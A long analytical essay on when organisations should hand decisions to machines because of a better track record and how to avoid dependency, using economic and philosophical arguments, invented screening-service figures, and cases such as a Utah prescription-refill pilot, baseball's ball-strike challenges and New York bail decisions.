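# Delegating decisions to machines on their track record, and how to avoid becoming dependent on them

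## What it means to delegate a decision on the record

Delegating a decision on a track record means letting a machine decide a class of cases because it measurably outperformed the people who used to decide them, on past cases with known outcomes. Suppose a screening service makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions a year. Its specialists get 8% of them wrong, a new system gets 5% wrong, and all errors are equally serious. Handing all the cases to the system would cut the errors from 800 a year to 500. Anyone who wants to keep the specialists in charge has to justify 300 extra errors a year, and the people affected by those errors will be hard to convince.

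But the handover changes more than the number of errors. The specialists who made 10,000 decisions a year now make none, or only review the system's. Some will leave, and the service will have little reason to replace them. The yearly comparison of the specialists' 8% error rate with the system's 5% also stops, because the specialists no longer decide cases themselves. Five years later, the managers may still believe that the system beats their specialists, but they will have no current way to check and no specialists to go back to if they are wrong. Nobody can tell from the record how much weight that deserves against 300 fewer errors a year.

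Organisations are making this choice now. Utah is letting an AI system from the company Doctronic process renewals of existing prescriptions in a pilot described in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In 2026, Major League Baseball let players appeal an umpire's ball-or-strike call to a camera system, which overturned 54% of the 10,557 calls they challenged, according to the L.A. Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026).

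### Delegation, reliance and dependency

*Delegation* means giving a system the power to settle a class of decisions, whether or not a human has the right to override it by replacing its decision in a particular case. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, stress that this involves more than dividing up a job, because authority and responsibility move with the task and someone has to answer for the result. *Reliance* means acting on a system's output without settling the question independently, which can happen without any grant of power. Specialists who copy the system's answer into a form rely on it, even if the decision is officially theirs.

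*Dependency* is reliance that an organisation can no longer withdraw in the time available at an acceptable cost. A person can rely on something completely without being dependent on it. An accountant may use a calculator for every long multiplication in her career and never check one on paper. If it breaks, she can take another from the drawer or do the sum slowly by hand, and she would notice a total ten times too large. The skill she has kept and the cheap replacement within reach protect her. In a two-hour examination, with no spare calculator and no memory of how to do long multiplication, she would be dependent. So we can't say whether the screening service depends on its system without knowing how quickly it would have to return to working without it, and how much it could afford to spend on doing so.

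A service can also become dependent on a system while a human still officially decides every case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a specialist needs an hour to decide a case from the raw file, and so decides eight a day. Over 250 working days, 10,000 cases come to 40 a day, which is work for five specialists. Once the system drafts every decision, one specialist can review and sign all 40, at twelve minutes each, and the service lets the other four go.

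Then the supplier withdraws the system. The remaining specialist clears eight cases a day, and another 32 pile up. If finding and training four more people takes nine months, the backlog reaches 6,000 cases. Unless those cases can wait or the service can find outside help it can afford, it was dependent on the system all along, though the signatures hid this.

Tomašev and colleagues say that how freely anyone delegates a task should depend partly on its reversibility, meaning whether someone can undo its effects. A drafted email, for example, is easy to take back, but a deleted database is not. Dependency is about whether someone can undo the delegation itself. The screening service could give every applicant a right of appeal, correct every error within a week, and still be unable to run without the system.

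### Who has the right to decide, and whose judgement settles the matter

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a board but often little control of it, and top executives often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose.

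Their explanation turns on who knows what. In the model, a boss (the "principal") and a subordinate (the "agent") each look into a set of possible projects. The boss learns enough to form her own view with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. When she has her own view, she picks the project she likes best. When she has none and he recommends something, she accepts it, because she would probably do worse by choosing blind. Her expected payoff is

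E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where B is the value to her of her best project, α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the project he prefers, and g(E) is what it costs her to find out. The middle term covers the cases in which he has real authority: she holds the right to refuse and he settles the matter.

The screening service fits this fairly well. The system has an answer for every file, so e is 1. If a specialist studies one file in ten closely enough to reach her own view, E is 0.1 and the system settles 9,000 of the 10,000 decisions. If she approves everything unread, it settles all of them. She still has all her formal authority, but the service makes 500 errors a year, as many as it would without her.

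A conscientious reviewer could still stop reading the files, because in Aghion and Tirole's model the gain from looking a little harder shrinks as the recommendations get better. That gain is B(1 − eα) before subtracting the extra effort. With e at 1, raising α from 0.80 to 0.95 cuts it to a quarter of what it was. Aghion and Tirole also assume that a boss who looks into the matter gets it right, whereas specialists who err in 8% of cases would sometimes replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

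Aghion and Tirole see a benefit in giving away the formal right too, because a subordinate whom nobody can overrule puts more effort into finding good projects. That benefit doesn't carry over to a screening system, which runs the same whether or not anyone can overrule it. So abolishing the override has to be justified on other grounds, chiefly that it saves reviewers' time and prevents the harm that bad overrides do.

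Workload also moves real authority. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the causes of this shift, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a modern example, a reviewer who approves three hundred proposals a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 96 seconds for each. The book applies Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to such a reviewer, who takes the blame for failures they lacked the information or power to prevent. It also notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation that deploys an AI agent and the person who reviews its work.

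To check whether a reviewer has real authority, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes testing for expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection within the organisation. It calls an arrangement without them "fictional human oversight". *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) adds the ability to ask for further checks, and warns that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and machines. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, makes effective oversight depend partly on whether the institution will bear the cost of an override. For example, a specialist has less authority than her contract suggests if her manager complains about every delay.

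The Utah pilot shows how hard it is to tell from outside who is deciding. In its first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every prescription renewal. Yet Pavelle, a founder of Doctronic, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that "the AI is still doing all the work". Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the remaining cases the system did not recommend renewal, and the physicians thought it too cautious 31% of the time, as the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports. The physicians therefore disagreed with the system in about 15% of all cases. This is some evidence that they are not merely rubber-stamping its decisions, but it is thin because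 the sample is small, the company's own physicians supplied the data, and a count of disagreements doesn't show which side was right.

Doctors may next lose the formal right to stop a prescription. In July, Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills, and that eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for a halt in March. As of October, a doctor still had to approve each renewal. A separate refill pilot in Utah, by the company August AI, already plans to make the change. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that prescribers will at first check refills before they reach the patient, but in later phases will check them only afterwards. A doctor who checks a refill afterwards can correct the next prescription but can't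 stop the one the patient has already received.

In baseball, the umpire calls every pitch that the batter lets go by, and the cameras are used only when a player objects, which happened 4.35 times a game according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. The machine's ruling on those calls is final. The league has completely given up formal authority over a very small class of decisions, while umpires keep real authority over nearly all the rest.

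### Predicting what will happen and deciding what matters

A decision needs an estimate of how things stand or will turn out, and a view of how good or bad each result would be. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) builds an economic model around this split. In textbook decision theory, a decision-maker chooses the action x with the highest expected value of u(x, θ), where θ is the true state of the world and u is the payoff from taking that action in that state. A prediction improves the estimated probabilities of the states but doesn't determine u. Agrawal and colleagues call the work of finding u "judgment", though *valuation* is a less ambiguous word.

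Their example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. The bank never knows for certain whether the payment is fraudulent, so it has to compare the cost of paying out on a fraud with the cost of offending an honest customer. In an invented case, the system predicts a 10% chance of fraud and a fraud costs the bank $200, so approving has an expected cost of $20. If refusing an honest customer costs the bank $10 in lost goodwill, refusing has an expected cost of $9, and the bank should refuse. If the lost goodwill is $50, refusing has an expected cost of $45, and the bank should approve. The prediction is the same in both cases, so even an excellent prediction isn't enough to settle the decision.

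A track record can measure how well a machine predicts outcomes far more easily than how well it values them. A charge eventually turns out to be fraudulent or not, so someone can count the correct predictions. No comparable event settles whether an honest customer's goodwill was worth $10 or $50, and it is hard to say what could settle how to weigh a missed illness against a needless biopsy. Tomašev and colleagues make the related point that tasks in which success is a matter of preference typically need a human to specify the values.

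Yet every error rate involves a value judgment, because it counts all errors as equally bad. The screening service's comparison was simple because it assumed this. Suppose instead that a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and that the specialists' 800 errors a year are 400 missed cases and 400 false alarms, while the system's 500 are 450 missed cases and 50 false alarms. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the specialists do 4,400 units a year and the system does 4,550. The system makes far fewer errors but would leave people slightly worse off. A service that delegates its decisions on the strength of the error rate also delegates the judgment of how bad each kind of error is, perhaps without noticing.

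Sometimes people have to settle what counts as an error before a record can exist. Baseball's rules do not say when a half-completed, or "checked", swing becomes a swing. Before a top minor league could let batters appeal these calls to the machine, the organisers had to pick a threshold. They chose a 45-degree angle between the head of the bat and the handle, as KSL's *Could checked-swing reviews curb strikeouts?* describes. The machine reversed 55.5% of the appealed calls. With a different angle, different calls would have been wrong, and the umpires' record would have changed even if they had made the same calls.

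How far valuation must stay with people is not settled. In the 2018 model, Agrawal and colleagues state as an assumption that only humans can do it. Their companion paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, ties the need for human judgement to objectives that nobody can write down as code, so machines might handle valuation when the objective can be coded. The same paper shows that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would make those decisions better. They can do so without making a mistake, because the improvement may not justify the time and effort.

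Whoever runs the screening service first has to ask whether a better record is a reason to defer to the system at all, meaning to let its judgement replace or outweigh her own, and when that reason stops applying. If the reason holds, she has to check the record itself before she delegates anything, and decades of psychological research comparing statistical formulas with experts can help somewhat. Then she can choose how much of the decision to delegate. After the handover, she has to turn her attention to the people and the market around the system: whether relying on it leads to relying on it more, what happens to the specialists' skill and vigilance, and whether competitors, suppliers and training schools still leave her able to stop using it. She can test whether she could still stop, and pay for safeguards where stopping is becoming harder. She should test early, while she still employs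 people who can decide a case without the system.

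## Why a better record is a reason to defer, and where that reason stops

The best-developed argument for deferring to a better decider comes from political philosophy, where the decider was usually a government. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority must be useful to the people it directs. *The Service Conception* sets out two of his conditions. Under the *normal justification thesis*, a person must be likely to act more closely in line with the reasons she already has if she lets the authority guide her. Under the *independence condition*, getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for herself.

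A patient with a suspicious mole wants the correct diagnosis and gains nothing from making it herself, so a diagnostic system can meet both conditions. But she could sensibly refuse to let a matchmaker with a superb record choose her husband, even though the matchmaker might choose better than she would.

Raz also thinks that people must be able to know that an authority meets the conditions. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani sees this requirement as a weakness in Raz's account. It is easy to skip this check with machines. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) mention a system in Washington, D.C., that stayed in use for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court, because people had long assumed that somebody had rigorously validated it.

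### The track-record argument

Suppose a specialist at the screening service still reads every file. Suppose too that her mistakes and the system's are independent, so that a file that misleads her is no more likely than any other to mislead the system, and that half the applicants should get a yes and half a no. Over 10,000 files, the results are:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
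| **Specialist right** | 8,740 | 460 |
| **Specialist wrong** | 760 | 40 |

They disagree on 1,220 files, or 12.2%, and the system is right on 760 of those, about 62%.

She has reason to defer because the system errs less often than she does on files of this kind. If she always adopts its answer, her error rate becomes the same as the system's. Raz, quoted in Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022), makes this point and adds that she can reach the authority's level only by letting its judgement replace hers entirely. If she sometimes overrules the system, she does worse, unless she can identify the files on which she is the better judge. For example, if she overrules it on 122 of the disputed files, chosen no better than at random, she corrects 46 errors and introduces 76, so the service makes 530 errors instead of 500.

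Raz's theory is mainly about what to do. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, extends it to what to believe. On her account, I should treat someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. Their belief then replaces my other reasons on the question, which philosophers call *preemption*. The authority doesn't have to be a person. Zagzebski's example is a GPS navigator, though she thinks authority between people also involves a kind of trust that doesn't apply to a navigator.

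Preemption still allows a person to stop deferring. In an example Jäger takes from Zagzebski, a doctor whose advice has always been sound tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should then stop treating the doctor as an authority. So even someone who has stopped using their own reasons on medical questions needs enough general sense to notice when something has gone badly wrong.

Arnon Keren, another defender of preemption, objects that the track-record argument works better for actions than for beliefs. An investor must either sell a share or keep it, but someone who disagrees with an expert can suspend judgement and so avoid believing something false. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgement too, and that we do best by following the expert then as well. Her reply doesn't help much with a system that always answers yes or no. If the screening service can order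 a further test, it might do well to suspend judgement on the 1,220 disputed files, because they contain 460 of the system's 500 errors. But it can only find those files by paying specialists to read all 10,000.

### Letting the system's answer replace one's own, or outweigh it

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects preemption for machines. He worries that people who see a system outperform experts will assume it has already taken their own reasons into account, when it may not have. A human expert asked about something beyond her expertise may hesitate or contradict herself, but many AI systems give no such warning. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained answer also has no other reasoning to replace it.

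He proposes instead a *total-evidence view*, on which a system's answer is one reason among others, to weigh with the rest. In practice, he thinks a person should defer by default and should withhold or revisit that deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system. For example, a service that tested its system on adults gets a file about a child.
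- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The person has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

In every other situation Lange has people defer, so in ordinary cases his rule leads to the same decisions as preemption.

His condition about conflicting authorities is hard to apply when a specialist is right 92% of the time and a system 95%, because it isn't clear whether the two are "comparably reliable". Jäger says we wouldn't normally treat someone with an 80% record as an authority over someone with 78%, and one could say something similar here. But then every one of the 1,220 disagreements is a reason to withhold deference, and the service still has to decide those files. If it tosses a coin for each, it makes 650 errors a year. If it sides with the specialist, it makes 800, the same as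 without the system. A small difference in reliability may be too little to make anyone an authority in the philosophers' sense and still be enough to decide which answer to act on.

A short calculation shows how much the two views disagree about the screening service. On an ordinary file, the odds of being right are 92 to 8, or 11.5 to 1, for the specialist and 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, for the system. The total-evidence view combines the two answers. If the sources are independent and yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the correct method is to weight each answer by the natural logarithm of its source's odds, then add the weights when the sources agree and subtract them when they disagree. The specialist's answer has a weight of 2.44 and the system's 2.94.

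The specialist's verdict alone can therefore never outweigh the system's. When she disagrees, the balance is still 0.50 in the system's favour, which corresponds to the 62% in the table. So someone who weighs both answers makes the same 10,000 decisions as someone who ignores the specialist.

They differ in how sure they should be. Someone who replaces her own answer with the system's is 95% sure of every decision. Someone who uses all the evidence is 99.5% sure when her answer and the system's agree, and 62% sure when they don't. This favours the total-evidence view, and it matters whenever the service has a spare appointment or a second test and has to decide who should get it.

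The decisions can differ once the specialist has more than a bare verdict. Her 92% is an average, and she will be surer of some files than others. To outweigh the system's 2.94, she has to be more than 95% sure of the file in front of her. Suppose she rings an applicant and learns that the service has attached somebody else's scan to the file. She can be nearly certain that an answer based on the scan is worthless, and the system had no way of detecting the mistake. Jäger discusses a similar example, in which an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson who looks up on a clear evening and can't see it can be right that the prediction failed without being good at astronomy.

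Knowing which files the specialist judges better than the system could prevent many errors. Suppose there are 10,000 files, and she is right on 99% of one half and 85% of the other, an average of 92%, while the system is right on 95% of each. If she can tell which half a file belongs to, the service can follow her on the first half and the system on the second. This produces 50 errors in the first half and 250 in the second, for a total of 300, compared with 500 if the service uses the system alone. But suppose she feels 99% sure of her answers in the first half and is right on only 93% of them. Following her there produces 350 errors and raises the total to 600, which is 100 more than with the system alone, and she might feel just as confident as she would if she were right on 99%.

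The two views therefore disagree only when someone has information about the particular case and knows how good that information is. A defender of preemption can accept most of this by treating the telephone call as outside the system's authority. A defender of total evidence has to accept that a specialist with a vague unease should usually ignore it. So how well people override the system in practice matters more in choosing between the views than how either side defines authority, and it also directly affects how much of a decision to hand over.

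These sums rest on some simplifying assumptions. If the specialist is 97% sure because of a shadow on the scan, and the system has already allowed for that shadow, weighing both answers in full counts the shadow twice. If the system reports that it is only 60% sure of a particular file, and such reports are reliable, she needs to be more than 60% sure to overrule it, not more than 95%. If nearly all applicants deserved a no, the sum would also have to include those starting odds, which could outweigh a lone yes from the system. If hard files mislead both of them, they disagree less often, but the system is still right in 300 more of the disagreements than she is, because she makes 800 errors and it makes 500.

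### Being right and having the right to decide

A dentist may know better than her patient whether he should give up sugar, but she can't forbid him to eat it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing better to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". Raz's theory is open to a version of this objection. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. A foreign civil service might run a country better than its elected government, but that wouldn't entitle it to take over.

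For most proposed handovers, the best reply to Estlund's objection is that nobody is claiming a right to rule on the strength of a record. The screening service already has the right to decide, presumably from a legislature or a health authority, and is choosing how to exercise it. Its specialists got their power because somebody appointed them, not because they were right 92% of the time. This reply works if the body that appointed them can properly choose the system instead, but it doesn't help a supplier who asks for the power to decide in return for a better record.

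It is harder to answer when many decisions are handed over. Each of fifty agencies might have excellent grounds for adopting a system, and citizens could still end up with no real part in how their country treats them. John Danaher, a legal philosopher, models his "threat of algocracy" on Estlund's argument. According to IEET's *Danaher Publishes The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he asks whether public bodies' growing reliance on algorithms creates problems for the legitimacy of their decisions. He thinks it does, because people have less room to take part in them. He considers resisting the algorithms and accommodating them, and doubts that either would work without giving up other things we value.

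One could reply that citizens don't take part in most official decisions now. They vote for the people who write the rules, and they could still do so when machines apply them. The disagreement is therefore partly over whether a legitimate government must involve people in its individual decisions, or only in setting the terms for those decisions. If setting the terms is enough, a good track record can justify a great deal of delegation, but people must still understand the systems well enough to change the terms, and Danaher worries partly that they won't.

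### Choices that people may have to make themselves

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers ought not to make certain choices even if they could. If he is right, better performance is not a reason to let computers make those choices. But his claim needs a justification that also determines which choices it covers.

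Criminal sentencing is a fairly good example of where a better record stops being a reason to defer. *Justice by Algorithm* argues that condemning an offender is a valuable part of a sentence, and that using algorithms threatens this value even when they only advise and even when they match human abilities. A judge who sentences a burglar to two years is telling him, on the public's behalf, that he did wrong. On this view, a machine that chose the same two years would not do all of the judge's job.

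I find it hard to extend the argument far, because few decisions condemn anybody. Decisions about lead pipes or faulty payments, for example, do not. Even in sentencing, the value of having a person do the condemning has to be weighed against the harm to a prisoner if a human judge's mistake adds a year in prison. *Justice by Algorithm* asks for "meaningful public control" over the algorithms, which suggests that it objects to how people use them and not only to their presence.

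Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give a wider reason to limit deference. They say a military system might correctly identify an enemy combatant whom soldiers may lawfully attack, but miss something about the situation that makes attacking him wrong. They think people can see such things through a practical judgement that nobody can write down as rules. If anyone could, they argue, someone probably would have coded it into the machines already. That argument is weak, because modern systems learn to do many things that nobody knows how to write down as rules, such as recognising a face. But the example does show that a record of correctly identified combatants measures the wrong thing, since a commander couldn't learn from it whether the system had ever picked out someone he should have spared.

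### A human decision, a reason and someone to answer for it

Some people want a legal right to have a human decide, and European data-protection law already provides a version of one. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines four grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, the affected person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the complaint that a machine's decision is not reasoned or individual enough, and harm to third parties. He finds that none justifies the right in general.

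Accuracy is a poor reason to insist on a human decision, because machines often make fewer errors. On dignity, *A Right to a Better Decision*, by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, quotes Huq's argument that being judged by a hurried official who ranks and dislikes you can be more humiliating than being judged by an impersonal machine. Huq concludes that people should usually have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" rather than a human one, provided that it takes due process, privacy and equality into account.

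Huq shows that the right isn't general, but not that it never exists. Coglianese notes that Huq himself allows exceptions where a decision involves fundamental choices of value. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, go further and reject the argument that humans decide so badly that machines must be an improvement. They think decisions about people raise special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of error rates leaves out. That is plausible for whether to take a child from her parents, but it seems much less so for whether a scan shows a tumour, which is also a decision about a person.

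Huq retells a case that people often use to support human decisions. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Taylor needed a human to correct the decision, and a well-run appeal could have provided that without a human making every initial decision. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for a right to this kind of appeal, modelled on due process.

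To contest a decision, though, a person needs to know the reasons for it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time for an unemployment-benefit ruling from three hours to five minutes. A tool reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommends an outcome with an analysis, and a human referee signs the ruling if she agrees. A claimant who loses will get written reasons signed by the referee, but they may not be the reasons she agreed with the outcome, and she may not be able to defend them if he asks.

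Human officials explain their decisions less than they seem to. Huq points out that governments often give no reasons, such as when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. A judge can also decide on instinct and find the reasons afterwards. If reasons served only to comfort the loser, 300 fewer errors would probably be worth more than an explanation.

But reasons also help people find errors, and this can reduce the system's lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the specialists make 800 errors, and applicants who read their explanations get half of them corrected on appeal. The system makes only 500, but its explanations are so vague that applicants get only a fifth of them corrected. Then 400 errors remain either way, and the system's better record doesn't help applicants. A service comparing the two should count the errors that remain after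 appeals.

Responsibility is a separate problem. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) explains that, on the usual philosophical view, a person is responsible for something only if she controlled the actions that caused it and could have known what she was doing. When a system wrongly refuses an applicant, its developers never saw the file and the manager who bought it couldn't have predicted that refusal, so perhaps nobody meets both conditions. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*.

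The manager did control the decision to hand over, however, and she knew that about 500 people a year would get the wrong answer. She can answer for that choice, and the service can compensate the people it harms without first proving that anyone deserves blame. Often no one was to blame under the old arrangement either, because a careful specialist who makes an honest mistake usually isn't at fault, and most of the 800 errors were presumably of that kind. The applicant does lose the chance to face someone who looked at his file and ask what she was thinking. This is a real loss, but I doubt many applicants would accept a 60% higher risk of error to avoid it.

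### The people who suffer the extra errors

Keeping the specialists in charge is also a decision, and it harms people. Each year they would get 760 files wrong that the system would have got right, and 460 right that the system would have got wrong. A handover would therefore hurt some people while helping others, but 300 more people a year would get a correct answer, or 3,000 over ten years.

People whom a specialist wrongly refuses are easy to overlook. They will probably never find out that a machine would have accepted them, because nobody ran their files through it. Those whom the new system wrongly refuses know that a machine made the decision, and can say that a human would have known better. If they are the only ones who can complain, managers will hear a great deal about the 460 and nothing about the 760.

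In 2018, community pressure led Flint, Michigan, to give up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and go back to human decisions. Huq reports that the humans had a far lower hit rate, so crews had to dig up more sound pipes for every defective one they found. It's hard to see how this protected anyone's dignity.

A service can fairly say that applicants have no right to the best possible decider when a better decision would cost much more. It could reduce its errors by having three specialists read each file, for example, and nobody thinks it wrongs people by not doing so. But this defence doesn't work if the more accurate system is also cheaper, as its supplier will normally claim. A service that turned the system down would then be spending extra money to make more mistakes, and would need to tell applicants what they were getting for it.

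Some applicants might care enough about having a human decide to choose the specialist and accept an 8% risk of error instead of 5%. If one applicant in ten did this, the service would make 30 more errors a year, all among people who had chosen the risk. This seems an attractive compromise where a mistake harms only the person who chose. It doesn't work for bail or for a pilot's medical examination, because other people would bear much of the risk and they haven't agreed to it.

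### Which decisions a record can justify handing over

A manager who wants to use these arguments could ask five questions before a handover:

1. Will some later fact show which answers were right, and have people settled how bad each kind of error is?
2. Does it matter more to get the right answer than to have a person give it?
3. Can the service show that the system beats the people it would replace, on cases like its own and after appeals?
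4. Did someone with the right to hand over the decision do so, and will they answer for it and give people enough information to contest the result?
5. Is the system's lead big enough to pay for what the service would lose if it had to go back?

Even a much better record can't justify handing a decision to a machine if no later fact can show who was right, or if it matters that a person decides. Missing evidence and a weak appeals process are also reasons not to hand it over, but the service can fix those and ask again.

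Deciding how large the machine's lead over people should be takes the most judgement. Zerilli and colleagues say that in high-stakes settings one generally shouldn't choose a system that reduces people to monitors unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert, because people become complacent when they supervise a machine that is reliable but imperfect. Even with complacent supervisors, the screening service would make fewer errors than its specialists did, so complacency alone isn't enough reason to reject the machine. A narrow lead is dangerous because the small reduction in errors does little to offset the harm of losing the specialists.

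Suppose the system is unavailable for one year in ten, and staff who are out of practice have to decide. The system prevents 2,700 errors in the other nine years, so using it reduces total errors over the decade unless the staff get more than 35% of cases wrong in the year without it. If the system erred in 7% of cases instead of 5%, it would prevent only 900 errors, and using it would increase total errors if the staff got more than 17% wrong.

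A better record is a good reason to let a machine choose where to dig up pipes in Flint. Digging shows what a pipe is made of, nobody needs a human to choose the site, and the city could return to its old method at any time, as it did. That reason mostly fails for criminal sentences. A court can check a prediction that someone will reoffend, at least among people it releases, but no later event shows that two years was the right punishment. In an unemployment claim, a system might establish what someone earned and when he left his job, while a referee decides whether he had good cause to leave and writes that part of the ruling herself.

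The screening service can defer to the system on these invented numbers, provided it keeps a working appeal and knows what its staff could do in a year without the system. It should also let a specialist stop a decision if she finds the wrong scan in the file. She needs good evidence that the system's record doesn't apply to that file, but she doesn't need a better record than the system's.

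## Reading a track record before the handover

In a real screening service, somebody has to measure error rates like the specialists' 8% and the system's 5% on past cases, and often it is the company selling the system. Before handing anything over, the manager has to find out whether the system really did better than her specialists. She also has to find out whether it will keep doing better once it makes the decisions, because a system can beat the specialists comfortably on past cases and still fail a year later.

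### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies that compared experts with statistical formulas. In a typical study, both predicted an outcome such as a student's success in graduate school from test scores, grades and ratings of reference letters. The formulas generally did better. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes looked for studies in which experts had beaten a formula that used the same recorded information, and found none.

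Dawes thought that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and then rated the disease's overall severity. Their ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

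Experts are also inconsistent. Goldberg built a formula to imitate how each of 29 clinical psychologists made diagnoses from a personality test. For 26 of them, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist, presumably because it applied the same rule every time.

Even a crude formula can predict better than experts. Dawes predicted how teachers would later rate graduate students at the University of Oregon by adding up each student's test scores, grades and college selectivity, weighted equally. His predictions correlated 0.48 with the ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. The admissions committee's judgements correlated 0.19, but that figure comes from only 23 students, because the committee's rating scale changed from year to year. With so few students, the committee's true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.24 and 0.56, so this example proves very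 little by itself.

The case against unaided experts is strong because so many studies support it. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from psychology and medicine and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6% to 16%. In about half, neither was clearly better. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

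A manager who knows this history should be less surprised and less impressed when a system beats her specialists. If a simple formula worked out on paper would beat them too, the system has to beat the formula. Suppose such a formula gets 5.5% of the screening service's cases wrong. The expensive system, which prevents 300 errors a year compared with the specialists, would prevent only 50 compared with the formula. The service could also keep using the formula if the system's supplier went bankrupt.

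The old studies don't settle every modern comparison. Most of them tested how well people combine recorded information, but a specialist who phones an applicant can learn something nobody recorded. Dawes's formulas also needed an expert to choose and code the variables, while a modern system trained on scans can learn what to look for from the images.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Another weakness of the Oregon study is that teachers could rate only the students the university had admitted, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, where the decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see.

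In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls working as a student for a company that made very small loans. He could check the machine's decisions where it was stricter than the loan officers, because he could look up whether borrowers it would have refused had repaid the loans the officers approved. He could not check its decisions where it was more generous, because the officers had refused those loans and there were no repayments to look up.

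Suppose the screening service also learns the truth only about applicants whom its specialists accept. On the earlier figures, the specialists and the system disagree about 1,220 of 10,000 files. The specialists accept 610 of those applicants, and in that group the system is right 380 times and the specialists 230 times, a lead of 150 for the system. The specialists refuse the other 610, so nobody learns how many of them deserved a yes. Overall, the system would lead by 760 if all of them did, and the specialists would lead by 460 if none did. The service therefore can't tell from its records alone whether the system or the specialists make fewer errors.

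Kleinberg and colleagues faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges decided whom to jail before trial, supposedly by predicting who would fail to return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to make the same prediction, but they could see outcomes only for the defendants judges had released.

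Their best solution used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although all of them see similar defendants. In an example with invented numbers, lenient judges see 1,000 defendants and release 900, of whom 130 miss their court date. Strict judges see 1,000 similar defendants and release 800, of whom 100 miss theirs. The algorithm then picks the 100 people it rates riskiest among the 900 the lenient judges released. If 50 of those 100 missed court, jailing them all would leave 800 people free, the same number as under the strict judges, but with 80 missed dates instead of 100. The outcomes are all known because the lenient judges had released everyone the algorithm would jail.

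This shows that the algorithm can choose whom to add to the jail, but not that it can choose whom to let out. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore had to estimate what would happen if it replaced the judges completely, assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar files. On that assumption, the algorithm could cut what they call crime, chiefly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime.

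Those figures are too favourable to the algorithm if judges jailed people for good reasons that aren't in the file, such as threats made in the courtroom. The researchers tested their results by assuming that jailed defendants were riskier than they looked on paper, and still found gains. They also checked whether the algorithm did well on missed court dates by doing worse on something else judges care about, such as violent crime, and found that it didn't. The work is careful, but the large numbers still come from a simulation, because no judge in the study released anyone on the algorithm's advice.

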